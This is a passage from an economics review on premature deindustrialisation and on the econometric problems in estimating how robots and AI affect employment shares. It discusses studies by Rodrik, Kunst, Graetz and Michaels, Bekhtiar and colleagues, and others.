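| Developed countries | −9.6 | +2.1* |
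| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4* | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

In the developed countries, manufacturing lost employment share but kept its share of output, as the technology explanation predicts. Latin America lost both. Countries there are usually too small to affect world prices, so, as in Liu's small trading country, faster productivity growth at home would draw workers into factories. Domestic automation therefore cannot explain why they deindustrialised. In Rodrik's model of a small economy, manufacturing's employment share rises or falls with the sign of

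*p* + *a*ₘ − *a*ₙ

where *p* is the growth of manufacturing's relative price on world markets, and *a*ₘ and *a*ₙ are productivity growth in manufacturing and in the rest of the economy. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in the factories and 1% elsewhere. If the relative price falls by 1% a year, the sum is +1 and manufacturing gains share. If it falls by 3%, the sum is −1 and manufacturing loses share, although the factories are still improving faster than everything else. Many Latin American and African countries opened to trade in the late 1980s and early 1990s and met these falling prices without their old protection. Rodrik describes the result as imported deindustrialisation.

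The world price of manufactures can fall because China has expanded or because factories in rich countries have automated, and the effect on a Brazilian shoemaker is the same. Automation abroad can therefore reduce factory jobs through trade, even in a country with no robots. Rodrik's model does not separate these two causes of the fall in price.

Price data also only weakly support the argument. According to Escaith, the price of manufacturing value added, relative to the whole economy, fell by 20–30% in the developed countries between 1995 and 2019, but by less than 5% in Latin America. Manufacturing thrived in the newer EU members even though its relative price fell steeply. Latin America's main price shock may have come before 1995, when tariffs fell, or cheap imports may have closed factories without much changing the prices charged by those that stayed open. Both explanations differ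 from the model's simple mechanism.

Rodrik also compared countries by what they export. After 2000, countries where manufactures made up less than 75% of exports were 12.0 points below their 1950s level, and those with a higher share were 8.9 points below. In a 2015 summary for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that the declines were much larger in the first group. But his check with Asian Development Bank data on 87 countries shows that both groups have lost almost the same employment share since the 1970s, 6.6 and 6.9 points. The difference in output remains in the larger sample, so the trade explanation fits output better than employment.

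### Which factory jobs disappeared

Kunst (2019), in *Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations*, used household surveys and censuses from 125 countries between 1960 and 2014 to study which kinds of jobs disappeared. The data record what factory workers did as well as where they worked. The income at which manufacturing's share of employment peaks fell from $18,700 before 1990 to $5,000 afterwards, in 2011 prices, while the peak share stayed at about 16%.

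| Factory occupation | Peak share of all employment, up to 1990 | Peak share of all employment, after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Labourers and other elementary jobs | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Clerks | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Craftsmen | 7.7% | 7.5% |

Machine operators, labourers and clerks account for all of the early decline. Most of these jobs required little schooling, and labourers earned about 24% less than the average factory worker. They were still good jobs by local standards. About 84% of operators and labourers were employees, compared with 57% of workers outside manufacturing, where many people work for themselves or their families without a contract. Workers who had not finished primary school also earned more in factories than with other employers, but that premium shrank in 10 of the 12 countries where Kunst could track it.

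Kunst argues that computers can take over much of the work of operators and clerks, so the pattern suggests that automation reached middle-income countries soon after rich ones. The standard index of routine work only partly supports his argument. Clerks have the highest score, at 2.34, but craftsmen score 1.15 and operators only 0.43, even though operators lost employment share and craftsmen did not. He explains this mismatch by arguing that machines had been replacing craftsmen since long before computers.

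Chinese competition could produce much the same pattern. China's export factories employ many operators, so the rival factories that closed elsewhere would have lost operators first, while village carpenters and bakers faced little competition from imports. Nobuya Haraguchi and co-authors argued in 2017 that China's entry into world markets explains the whole problem, and that other countries will be able to industrialize as China moves into more advanced products. Kunst considers a large return of unskilled factory work unlikely, because the machines will have spread by then. He does not claim that automation caused all of the job losses, and his occupational data cannot show how much it caused.

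The poorest countries did not have this early decline. Below about $9,000 per person, manufacturing's employment share was higher after 1990 than it had been at the same income before, and about 42% of the world's people lived in countries below that line in 2014. Cambodia, Ethiopia and Vietnam were among the ten countries with the largest gains in operators, labourers and clerks, while South Africa, Costa Rica and Jamaica were among the ten with the largest losses.

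### How much depends on the sample and the branch

The evidence that sub-Saharan Africa deindustrialised depends on excluding Mauritius, a successful exporter of manufactures, from the 11 countries in the sample. Without Mauritius, the region's employment share after 2000 is 3.5 points below its 1960s level. With Mauritius included, it is 0.7 points above, a difference that is not statistically significant.

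The size of the shift in the peak also depends on the form of the regression. Kunst allowed the whole curve to move up or down after 1990, but Rodrik did not. When Kunst used Rodrik's specification, his estimate of income at the pre-1990 peak fell from $18,700 to $11,000, so the estimated shift to lower incomes was much smaller. Only 43 of Kunst's 125 countries have a survey from both periods. In his main specification, income had no statistically significant relationship with manufacturing employment before 1990, so his estimate of the earlier peak is less reliable than his estimate of the later one.

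Escaith used a more flexible method that estimates the shape of the curve from the data. Manufacturing employment still follows a hump, with a peak at about $12,000 in 2015 prices. Manufacturing's share of output in developing countries has three humps, the first at about $1,500 and the last at about $20,400. A single peak fitted to such a curve is of little use for predicting where any one country's share will start to fall.

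Fiona Tregenna and Antonio Andreoni raised a related objection in 2020, arguing that branches of manufacturing follow very different paths and that the hump is flatter for branches with more advanced technology. A country that loses clothing factories while gaining electronics plants is in a different position from one that loses both, even if manufacturing's total share falls by the same amount.

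In Escaith's output data by level of technology, about three quarters of developing countries had a low-technology share close to what their income would predict in 2007, but only 38% did by 2019. China, Vietnam and Bangladesh were above the predicted level in 2019, and India, Chile and Tunisia were below it. Mexico was above it in both low- and high-technology manufacturing, although Latin America is usually the main example of premature deindustrialisation. In South Africa, low-technology branches were at about the expected level in both 1995 and 2019, while medium- and high-technology branches fell from above it to below it.

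## What a regression on employment shares can and cannot identify

Because so many forces can lower industry's share of employment, economists try to isolate automation by comparing many countries over many years. Data that follow whole countries in this way form a country panel. Most studies fit some version of this equation, which resembles Rodrik's but adds a measure of technology:

*s*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *β* *T*ᵢₜ + *γ* *X*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

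Here *s*ᵢₜ is a sector's share of employment in country *i* and year *t*, *T*ᵢₜ is the technology measure, such as robots per 10,000 workers, and *X*ᵢₜ is a set of controls such as income and population. The error *ε*ᵢₜ is the part of the share that the other terms don't explain. The aim is to estimate *β*, the change in the share associated with a one-unit increase in the technology measure.

The country effect *α*ᵢ, like the one in Rodrik's equation, removes lasting differences between countries, including differences in statistical practice. Including it can greatly change the estimate. In a master's thesis on 31 countries, *The Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment Occupations*, Marukyan (2025) regressed the number of medium-skilled manufacturing workers on the number of robots. Without country effects, each extra robot was associated with about 19 more workers, because large industrial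 countries have many of both. With country effects, each extra robot was associated with four fewer workers, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The year effect *τ*ₜ removes anything that moves all countries equally, such as a world recession. The controls remove changes associated with income or population. The regression then tests whether a country that automated unusually fast also had an unusually large fall in the employment share.

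Suppose robots per 10,000 workers rise from 100 to 200 in country A and from 50 to 100 in country B. Industry's share falls by 5 percentage points in A and 3 in B. A added 50 more robots per 10,000 workers than B and lost 2 more points, so *β* is −0.04, or −4 points per 100 robots. That accounts for 4 of A's 5 points and 2 of B's 3. The year effect captures the other point, which both countries lost.

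### Three sectors that must add up to 100

The employment shares of agriculture, industry and services always add up to 100%. If researchers run the equation once for each sector with the same method, observations and explanatory variables, the three estimates of *β* therefore add up to zero. Researchers often treat these estimates as three separate findings, although any two determine the third. If 100 more robots lower industry's share by 4 points, the shares of the other two sectors rise by a combined 4 points, even if no service employer has hired anyone.

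*Artificial Intelligence and Service, Industrial, and Agricultural Employment* (Algül, 2024) covers 17 developed countries from 1998 to 2017 and uses patents to measure AI. The table gives the change in each sector's share, in percentage points, for a one-unit rise in the natural log of AI patents. Multiplying by 0.69 gives the effect of a doubling. DOLS and FMOLS are two methods for estimating long-run relationships.

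| Sector | DOLS | FMOLS |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | −1.62 | −1.49 |
| Services | +2.12 | +1.87 |
| Agriculture | −0.50 | −0.76 |
| Sum | 0.00 | −0.38 |

Algül concludes that AI generally benefits employment in services and may threaten jobs in industry and agriculture. In the DOLS column, however, the figure for services is the sum of the other two with the sign reversed, so the column contains only two independent results. The FMOLS figures don't sum to zero, probably because FMOLS adjusts each series separately before estimating. They imply that doubling AI patents would leave the three shares adding up to 99.7%, which is impossible.

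One remedy is to model all the shares at once. The compositional logit model, described in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023), makes the logarithm of the ratio between any two shares depend on the explanatory variables. Its predicted shares always lie between 0 and 100% and add up to 100%. But a rise in the ratio of service to industrial workers could still come from either fewer industrial workers or more service workers.

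### Trends that line up by accident

Employment shares and technology both change slowly and mostly in one direction, so they can be closely correlated even if they are unrelated. Suppose industry's share falls by 0.3 points a year in country A and 0.1 in country B, while AI patents grow by 10% a year in A and 5% in B. Year effects remove only the trend that the two countries have in common. The remaining variation in each series is a straight line, so the regression fits perfectly over any number of years. The estimate implies that doubling AI patents lowers industry's share by about 3 points. Any other series that grew at a steady rate, and faster in A than in B, would fit just as well, even spending on pet food.

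Over 20 years this regression has 40 observations, but they amount to one comparison between two countries. Adding countries makes an accidental match less likely, but countries that patent more tend to be rich, and rich countries differ in many other ways that affect the pace of structural change. A researcher can give each country its own trend as well as its own constant. If robots spread steadily, though, the trends also absorb much of the robots' real effect.

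Slow change also makes results look more precise than they are. A panel of 17 countries over 20 years has 340 observations, but if a country's share stays above its predicted level for a decade, ten of those observations reflect one event. In the extreme case, where each country's 20 years contain no more information than a single year, the true margin of error is about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) the one calculated by treating all 340 observations as independent. Imputed employment figures make this worse because they increase the number of observations without adding evidence.

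### Robots that follow a shortage of workers

Causation can also run from the labour market to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the growth of robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 with population ageing, measured as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of workers in their late fifties and older to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption. The ratio was expected to rise by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States. In their main estimate, a rise that is larger by 0.20 is associated with three more robots per thousand industrial workers, which is half the difference in robot adoption between the two countries. They argue that middle-aged and younger people do most manual production work, and companies buy machines when those workers become scarce.

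There is good evidence that ageing leads to robot adoption and not the reverse. When Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates, which later robots cannot have affected, the estimate barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.78 robots a year per thousand workers for each unit of ageing. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption, but past ageing did not. Ageing was also not linked to computers or to machines that workers operate by hand, which suggests that companies were replacing production workers and not just investing more. Some estimates were larger because of South Korea, which had both the fastest ageing and the most new robots, but they stayed significant when the researchers reduced its influence.

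Population aging is a serious difficulty for a regression of employment shares on robots. Suppose a country has 200 workers, 50 of them in industry. Ten welders retire, no young people apply, and the factory buys robots. Industry's share falls from 25% to 21% as the number of robots rises, so the regression gives a negative *β*, although the shortage of welders came first. An older population also buys more health and social care, which moves workers into services whether or not factories automate. The bias will probably last, since *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reports a projection that the share of Americans aged 65 and over will rise from 17% in 2022 to 23% in 2050.

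Controlling for ageing helps, but some controls can bias the estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo were wary of controlling for changes in schooling and women's employment, because ageing affects both, so holding them constant could remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Income is also what economists call a "bad control" in a regression on employment shares. If robots make a country richer and richer people spend more on services, holding income constant excludes one of the main ways automation moves workers. But omitting income mixes the effect of robots with everything else that made the country rich.

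### Relative and aggregate effects

In the first example, the year effect absorbed the one percentage point of industry's share that both countries lost. A world recession could explain that loss, but so could robots. If automation everywhere makes manufactured goods cheaper, people may spend more of their money on services, even in countries with few robots. Because the year effect absorbs any such common change, *β* measures a relative effect, the difference between more and less automated countries, and not the aggregate effect on all of them together. Multiplying *β* by the average increase of 75 robots gives a fall of 3 points, which leaves out the common point in the average fall of 4.

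The error can also go the other way. Suppose A and B have equal workforces of constant size, and A's carmakers use their extra robots to take customers from B's. Industry's share rises by 1 point in A and falls by 1 point in B. The estimate of *β* is then +0.04, which seems to show that robots create factory jobs, although the total number in the two countries has not changed.

Removing the year effects does not solve this, because *β* would then pick up every change that all countries shared, including the 2009 recession and the growth of China's exports. No choice of controls can recover the aggregate effect from differences between countries. To estimate it, economists need a model of how countries and sectors affect each other, such as the Ngai–Pissarides model, and the estimate then depends on the model's assumptions.

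### Long differences, cointegration and lagged values

A long difference is the change between the first and last years of the data, so each country supplies a single observation. Acemoglu and Restrepo used long differences in their study of ageing. The method ignores short-run fluctuations and does not exaggerate the amount of evidence, but it leaves few observations. With 17 countries, a regression that estimates a constant, one technology measure and four controls has 11 degrees of freedom. Different existing trends across countries still distort the result, as does an unrepresentative end year, such as one in a recession.

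Cointegration tests help separate real long-run relationships from accidental ones between non-stationary series, which wander without returning to a fixed level. Two such series are cointegrated if they never drift far apart. If a test finds cointegration, FMOLS and DOLS can estimate how one series moves with the other in the long run. DOLS adds past and future changes in the explanatory variables to the regression to correct for short-run feedback. But the tests are unreliable with only 20 years or so of data, and a sector's employment share must stay between 0 and 100%, so it cannot wander indefinitely as the method assumes. Cointegration also does not show which series drives the other, or whether something else drives both.

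Other studies add last year's share to the explanatory variables, because employment changes slowly. With country effects, this creates a bias, since each country's average includes the errors from every year. The bias is severe with five years of data and mild with 20. The system generalised method of moments (system GMM) avoids it by using a country's earlier values to predict its recent ones. It assumes that those earlier values are unrelated to the current error. If a government expands technical training over several years, both past robot purchases and current employment may reflect it, in which case the assumption fails. The method also works best with hundreds of firms or households, and there are fewer than 200 countries.

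### Instruments and shift-share designs

An instrument is a variable that affects the technology measure but is otherwise unrelated to employment. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) used robot growth in South Korean industries to predict robot adoption in Europe. This assumes that Korean robots affect European workers only through European robots, which is doubtful for a study of jobs because a Korean carmaker that automates can also take customers from a European one. Marukyan used Germany's robot stock to predict other countries' robots, but the prediction was too weak to be useful. With year effects, it would have no predictive power, because the German figure in any year is the same for every country.

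The most common instrument in research on robots is a shift-share instrument. For each country or region *i*, it multiplies the share of workers in each industry *k* in some early year (*s*ᵢₖ) by a change in that industry elsewhere (*g*ₖ), and adds up the results:

*z*ᵢ = Σ *s*ᵢₖ *g*ₖ

Suppose robots in other countries rise by 40 per 1,000 workers in carmaking and by 2 in food processing. Country A has 10% of its workers in carmaking and 5% in food, so its predicted increase is 4.1 robots per 1,000 workers. Country B has 2% in carmaking and 12% in food, so its predicted increase is 1.0. The calculation does not use the decisions of companies in A and B, which removes the most obvious source of reverse causation.

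In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) explain that the instrument is valid if either the changes *g*ₖ are as good as random across many industries or the shares *s*ᵢₖ are unrelated to other causes of changes in employment. They consider the second condition implausible in research on robots, because a region's industrial mix determines its exposure to nearly every industrial shock. Studies of Chinese imports, for example, use essentially the same shares. In the example, A is a carmaking country, so the estimated effect of robots would include the effect on employment of a slump in car sales or a new emissions rule.

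The remaining condition is that there are many random changes, and robots are too concentrated in one industry to meet it. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share instrument to compare American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. Carmaking received 81% of the country's new industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. The instrument covers 19 industries, but cars carry 72% of the total weight (counting negative weights as positive), and by the paper's calculation the evidence is equivalent to about two independent industry changes. For example, four industries with weights of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about two, because one divided by the sum of the squared weights is 1.9.

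Altindag and colleagues also found that robots lowered local employment early in the study period and raised it later. Either robots had different effects at different stages, or the later estimate partly reflects the recovery of carmaking after 2009. Their checks for swings in the car industry support their main result, on applications for disability benefits, but do less to show which of these explanations is right.

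The industries that use robots employ only some of the workforce, so the shares *s*ᵢₖ do not add up to one, and a country with a large industrial sector automatically gets a high value of the instrument. This is a particular problem when the outcome is an employment share, because countries that start with a large industrial sector have more of it to lose. Borusyak and colleagues recommend controlling for the total of the shares, which here is close to industry's initial share of employment. With only a few dozen countries, this control may leave little variation.

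### Two country panels on AI

Algül's study has several of these faults at once. It measures AI by counting patents protected in at least two patent offices, including one of the world's five largest, and assigns them to the inventors' countries. The controls are GDP, population, investment and inflation. The published equations have no country or year effects, and the study reports a single constant for each regression, so the estimates probably mix lasting differences between countries with changes over time.

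The number of AI patents ranges from 0.8 to 1,315 per country and year. The DOLS estimate implies that moving from the lowest to the highest number would lower industry's share of employment by 12 percentage points, two thirds of the range of industrial shares in the data. AI was a small industry before 2017, so an effect this large is hard to believe. More likely, countries with large research sectors already had small industrial sectors.

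The statistical tests do not support the method either. Algül reads the first test as showing that all the series are stationary, which would make cointegration methods unnecessary. But the test's null hypothesis is that every country's series is non-stationary, so rejecting it shows only that at least one is stationary. The second test showed no long-run relationship for industry, the sector with the most worrying result. Algül advises caution about that estimate but still treats it in the conclusion as evidence of a threat to industrial jobs.

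Even if the estimates were right, they would not show large job losses in industry. Algül also estimates that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of AI patents raises the share of people aged 15 and over who have a job by 3.04 percentage points. Combining this with the sector estimates, starting from the averages in the data, gives the effect of doubling AI patents on the number of jobs.

| Per 100 people aged 15 and over | Before | After doubling AI patents |
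|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 56.3 | 58.4 |
| Industrial jobs | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Service jobs | 40.9 | 43.3 |

Industry's share falls by 1.1 points, but the number of industrial jobs falls by only about 1%, which is well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the fall in the share comes from growth in services.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Çetin and Kutlu, 2025) uses system GMM to study 29 countries from 2017 to 2021. The outcome is the percentage of people aged 15 and over who have a job, so the study has no separate results for industry or services. AI is measured with a Stanford University index that combines 23 indicators, including publications, patents and investment. Each extra point on the index is associated with an employment rate 0.03 percentage points higher, or about half a percentage point for a one-standard-deviation difference in the index.

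Çetin and Kutlu control for the unemployment rate, which prevents their study from detecting the most feared effect of AI, higher unemployment. The employment rate equals the percentage of adults in the labour force multiplied by the proportion of them who are not unemployed. If 60% of adults are in the labour force and AI raises the unemployment rate from 5% to 8%, the employment rate falls from 57% to 55.2%. With that control, none of this fall counts towards the estimated effect of AI, which can reflect only people who enter or leave the labour force.

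The model also has no year effects, although the period includes the pandemic. Private investment in AI roughly doubled from 2020 to 2021, as many countries recovered from lockdowns, so the estimate may partly measure the recovery. The index also includes a measure of hiring in AI jobs, which tends to rise when companies are hiring generally. The previous year's employment rate has almost no effect in the model (−0.06), whereas employment rates usually change little from one year to the next. This casts doubt on the method, which was chosen to handle that persistence. The instruments narrowly pass their test at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of 0.093.

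In a second version, Çetin and Kutlu let the effect of AI vary with output per worker. The effect is smaller in more productive countries and falls almost to zero at the highest output per worker in the data. They suggest that companies in such countries use AI more to cut costs, but the result has the same weaknesses as the main one.

Koseoglu and Yucel (2025), in *On the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, avoid some of these problems. They include country and year effects, and they use the number of employed people in 78 countries between 2000 and 2023, so a gain for one group does not require a loss for another. A 10% rise in high-impact AI publications is associated with about 2% more high-skilled workers aged 25 to 54 a year later. But a growing university system could explain this association, since it employs more professionals and publishes more research, and publications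 are a poor measure of AI use in offices. In the abstract, they warn that young and low-skilled workers face greater risks of displacement, yet their estimate for low-skilled workers under 25 is positive.

### Data that would show job loss

Researchers with country panels could learn more, with little extra work, by reporting numbers of workers as well as shares, as in the calculation from Algül's estimates. But worker counts still show only net changes. If factories in one country cut 12 jobs and create 10 while factories in another cut 2 and create none, both countries have a net loss of 2 jobs, but six times as many jobs disappear in the first. Koseoglu and Yucel cite a study of Japanese manufacturing by Ni and Obashi (2021) that measured job creation and job destruction separately. Where industries adopted more robots, firms both created and destroyed jobs at higher rates, with destruction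 rising more. A study of net employment would have found a modest loss and missed most of the jobs created and destroyed.

Counts of jobs created and destroyed do not separate dismissals from retirements. To do that, researchers need records that link workers to their employers year after year, like the Dutch ones that Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used. They also need to know where people go after leaving a firm, since some may find a similar job within a month and others may never work again.

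Individual records and area totals can give opposite results. Altindag and colleagues found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications for federal disability benefits by about 8 per 100,000 people of working age. They also describe Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026), who studied people leaving employment after robots arrived and found that some who lost their jobs went on to receive disability benefits. Both results can be true if robots made work less physically demanding for those who stayed. Most studies of individuals also measure relative effects, because they compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones. Individual records are often confidential and differ between countries, so it is hard to build a panel of many countries from them.

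## What country-industry data show about robots

A country-industry panel follows each industry in each country, so researchers can compare carmaking with textiles within Germany instead of comparing Germany with Italy. A national recession or a general labor shortage affects both industries, so the comparison removes much of its influence. However, the estimates are relative effects between industries and leave out spillovers.

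### Graetz and Michaels

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) set the pattern for this research. It covers 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and combines the IFR's robot data with EU KLEMS figures on output, hours and pay. Its 14 industries are nine branches of manufacturing, plus mining, farming, construction, utilities, and education and research. It leaves out shops, banks, hospitals and most other services.

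Graetz and Michaels use long differences, with one observation for each industry in each country. They rank these observations by the increase in robots per million hours worked and use the rank, from 0 to 1, as the explanatory variable. When the outcome is the logarithm of output per hour, a coefficient of 0.5 means that output per hour grew by a factor about 65% larger in the top-ranked industry than in the bottom-ranked one.

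Industries that were already growing may have bought more robots, so Graetz and Michaels also used two instruments. Both use American data for 1980, before industrial robots were common. The first, replaceable hours, is the share of an industry's hours worked in occupations whose titles match jobs that robots could later do, such as welding. The second is how much an industry's work involved reaching and handling, compared with other physical demands.

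"Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to yearly growth in output per hour, raised total factor productivity, and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they lowered the share of work done by low-skilled people.

### A few industries have nearly all the robots

The averages below come from *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021), which re-analyses the same data. The last column shows each industry's average position in the ranking.

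| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 | 0.87 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 | 0.88 |
| Metals | 2.37 | 4.04 | 0.79 |
| Food | 0.34 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Mining | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
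| Utilities | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

If a full-time worker works 1,800 hours a year, transport equipment had about 24 robots per 1,000 workers in 2007, and construction had one robot for every 18,500 workers. Robots per million hours rose by an average of 1.799 in manufacturing and mining and by 0.032 in the other four industries. Transport equipment had a larger rise than the four industries with the next-largest rises combined.

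The ranking hides most of the differences in how many robots industries added. Education and utilities are 0.22 apart in the ranking, although their robot use rose by almost the same tiny amount. Transport equipment and food are only 0.11 apart, although transport equipment added nearly seven times as many robots per hour worked. In an earlier draft, also called *Robots at work*, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated that the median industry had added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than one at the 5th percentile, while an industry at the 95th percentile had added 7.823 more than the median. The ranking treats these two gaps as equal.

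Graetz and Michaels used ranks because, with the raw numbers, a few car industries dominate the regression and the instruments predict robot use too weakly to be reliable. But ranks give a lot of influence to industries with almost no robots. The regressions also weight each industry by its share of employment, which adds to the influence of big employers such as construction and education.

### The same regressions without the industries that have few robots

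The instruments are also a problem because they come from American data and have only one value per industry, the same in every country. A regression that uses them therefore cannot include a constant for each industry to remove lasting differences between, say, education and carmaking. The estimated effect of robots then includes any such difference that is correlated with robot use.

Bekhtiar and colleagues therefore ran the regressions twice, once on all 14 industries and once on manufacturing and mining alone. They also added controls for workforce age and import competition. The table shows their estimates using the replaceable-hours instrument. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

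| Outcome (change in logarithm, 1993–2007) | All 14 industries, original controls | All 14 industries, added controls | Manufacturing and mining, original controls | Manufacturing and mining, added controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +1.032 | +1.207 | +0.516* | +0.614 |
| Total factor productivity | +0.762 | +0.905 | +0.651 | +0.716 |
| Prices | −0.728 | −0.879 | −0.415* | −0.496* |
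| Hours worked | −0.472* | −0.682 | +0.717 | +0.617* |
| Hourly wages | +0.084 | +0.049* | −0.021* | −0.054 |

Bekhtiar and colleagues' preferred estimate of robots' effect on productivity is 0.614, about half the estimate for all industries, 1.207. The larger estimate would mean that robots had raised productivity in the whole economy by about 13.5% by 2007, which they consider unreasonably high, while the smaller one implies 4.4%. When they repeated Graetz and Michaels's benchmark calculation, the gain fell from 5.1% to 3.5%, or about 0.25 percentage points a year. They compare this with steam engines, which added about 0.35 points a year in Britain between 1850 and 1910.

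The wage result changes from a gain to a loss. The added controls account for about a quarter of the change, and leaving out the other four industries accounts for the rest. Even with all 14 industries, the gain is no longer significant once the regression controls for age and for changes in the share of women. The loss is concentrated among workers with a middle level of education.

The problem with mixing the industries is clearest in hours worked. Between 1993 and 2007, hours fell by an average of 16% in manufacturing and mining and rose by 2% in the other four industries. Suppose carmaking has a rank of 0.9 and loses 12% of its hours, and textiles has a rank of 0.5 and loses 20%. Education, at 0.4, and construction, at 0.3, each gain 2%. The best-fitting line through all four points falls by 23 percentage points from the bottom of the ranking to the top, which makes it look as if robots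 destroyed jobs. A line through carmaking and textiles alone rises by 20 points over the same range. The first line mostly measures the difference between factories and other industries, a difference that imports or Baumol's mechanism could also explain.

The negative effect on hours in the full sample becomes significant only with age controls. It is also not part of the original finding; Graetz and Michaels reported no significant effect on employment.

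The positive estimate for hours in manufacturing and mining, +0.617, means that industries with more robots shrank less, not that robots made them grow. Output equals hours multiplied by output per hour, so the two estimates imply that the logarithm of output rose by 1.231, twice as much as that of output per hour. Under Bessen's rule, that would require a price elasticity of demand of about 2, far above his recent figures for American industries. Sales taken from foreign rivals could explain part of the gap, as could industries that were growing anyway and bought robots as they expanded. The estimate for hours is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +1.3.

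A regression with a constant for each industry needs no instrument and compares the same industry across countries, such as German carmakers with French or Italian ones. The estimated effect of robots on hours is then close to zero, at −0.030 in the full sample and +0.056 in manufacturing and mining. The estimated effect on output per hour is positive in both samples but no longer significant in either.

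### The instrument that changes sign

An instrument must affect the variable it predicts in the same direction throughout the sample, a condition economists call monotonicity. The reaching and handling instrument does not meet it. Across all 14 industries, those with more reaching and handling work in 1980 later adopted more robots (coefficient 2.141), but within manufacturing, those with more of this work adopted fewer (coefficient −4.466).

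The likely reason is that textile and food factories involve the most reaching and handling, but carmakers bought the robots. Robots could weld car bodies but lacked the dexterity to sew shirts. In the full sample, the instrument mostly distinguishes factories from utilities and schools.

Because the first-stage coefficient is negative in manufacturing, the estimated effect of robots on productivity changes sign too. An instrumental estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on robots. In manufacturing, the instrument is associated with faster growth in output per hour, with a coefficient of 4.424. Dividing by −4.466 gives −0.99, which would mean that robots make workers less productive. The estimate for all 14 industries is +1.02. In one version of the manufacturing regression, the instrument passes the usual test of strength, so that test alone would not reveal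 the problem. With mining included, the first-stage coefficient is still negative but no longer significant. Other researchers have used the same instrument, and their results are worth rechecking.

### What survives

Robots still raise output per hour and total factor productivity when the sample is limited to industries that use them. The version published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), also reports that the productivity effect halves and the wage effect reverses. The estimated effect on prices is still negative but no longer statistically significant, so there is no longer clear evidence that customers received the savings.

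The findings on skills are much weaker when only manufacturing and mining are included. Across all 14 industries, robots lower low-skilled workers' share of hours by 13.7 percentage points from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In manufacturing and mining, the fall is 0.5 points and not significant. High-skilled workers' share still rises there, but by 0.9 points, compared with 4.3 across all 14 industries.

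Bekhtiar and colleagues found no loss of employment in the industries most exposed to robots, but they warn against extending this finding to the whole economy. Their productivity estimates for 2010 to 2015 were about as large as those for the earlier period but not statistically significant, partly because the data on workers' ages were cruder. A study that ends in 2007 provides little evidence about the robots that factories have bought since, and China had hardly begun to install robots by then.

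### Routine jobs in 37 countries

*The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs* (de Vries, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to 19 industries in 37 countries from 2005 to 2015. Sixteen of the countries are emerging or formerly communist economies, including China, India, Brazil and Poland. The main outcome is the share of each industry's workers who do routine jobs, which consist of following well-defined procedures. This differs from sectors' shares of total employment, the measure used elsewhere in the subject, because a car industry could halve its workforce without changing its share of routine jobs.

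The share of routine jobs fell by about 4 percentage points on average over the decade. The fall was 4.7 points larger in the industries that ranked highest for robot adoption than in those that ranked lowest. Using replaceable hours as an instrument for robot adoption raises this difference to 12 points. The loss was entirely in manual jobs such as machine operation and assembly, while the share of managers, engineers and other professionals rose. The shares of the four types of job add up to 100%, so the fall in the manual share largely accounts for the rise in the professional share.

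Several checks weaken the result. Robots explain only about 2% of the variation in routine shares. Robot adoption after 2005 is also associated with the fall in routine work between 2000 and 2005, at almost the same rate, about 4 points per decade. Some industries already had robots by 2000, so this does not prove that the link is accidental. But with a constant for each industry, the estimate falls from 4.7 points to 1.6, which is probably closer to the truth. Without education and research, an industry with almost no robots, the instrumented estimate narrowly misses significance at the 10% level. Bekhtiar and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too.

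De Vries and colleagues found no significant effect on total employment, and they conclude that robots changed the kinds of work people do without replacing jobs. Their estimate is too imprecise for that conclusion. Without the instrument, the 95% confidence interval runs from employment growing 1.8 percentage points a year slower in the industries with the most robots to growing 1.1 points faster. With the instrument, it runs from 8.7 points slower to 3.2 points faster. Even growth 1.8 points slower, sustained for ten years, would leave an industry with about a sixth fewer workers than it would otherwise have.

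The link between robots and routine jobs nearly disappears in emerging countries. The instrumented estimate is a fall of 15.6 points in rich countries and 2 points in emerging ones. De Vries and colleagues attribute the difference to wages. A robot that is worth buying to replace a worker who earns €30 an hour is often not worth buying to replace one who earns €3, so the same technical advance displaces more people in rich countries.

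### The ILO's estimate for emerging countries

Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Robots worldwide*, an ILO working paper. Using data from 41 countries, they estimated that robots lowered employment between 2005 and 2014 by 0.54% in developed countries and by about 14% in emerging ones. They used the trend in the logarithm of each series, which smooths out recessions, instead of the change between two years.

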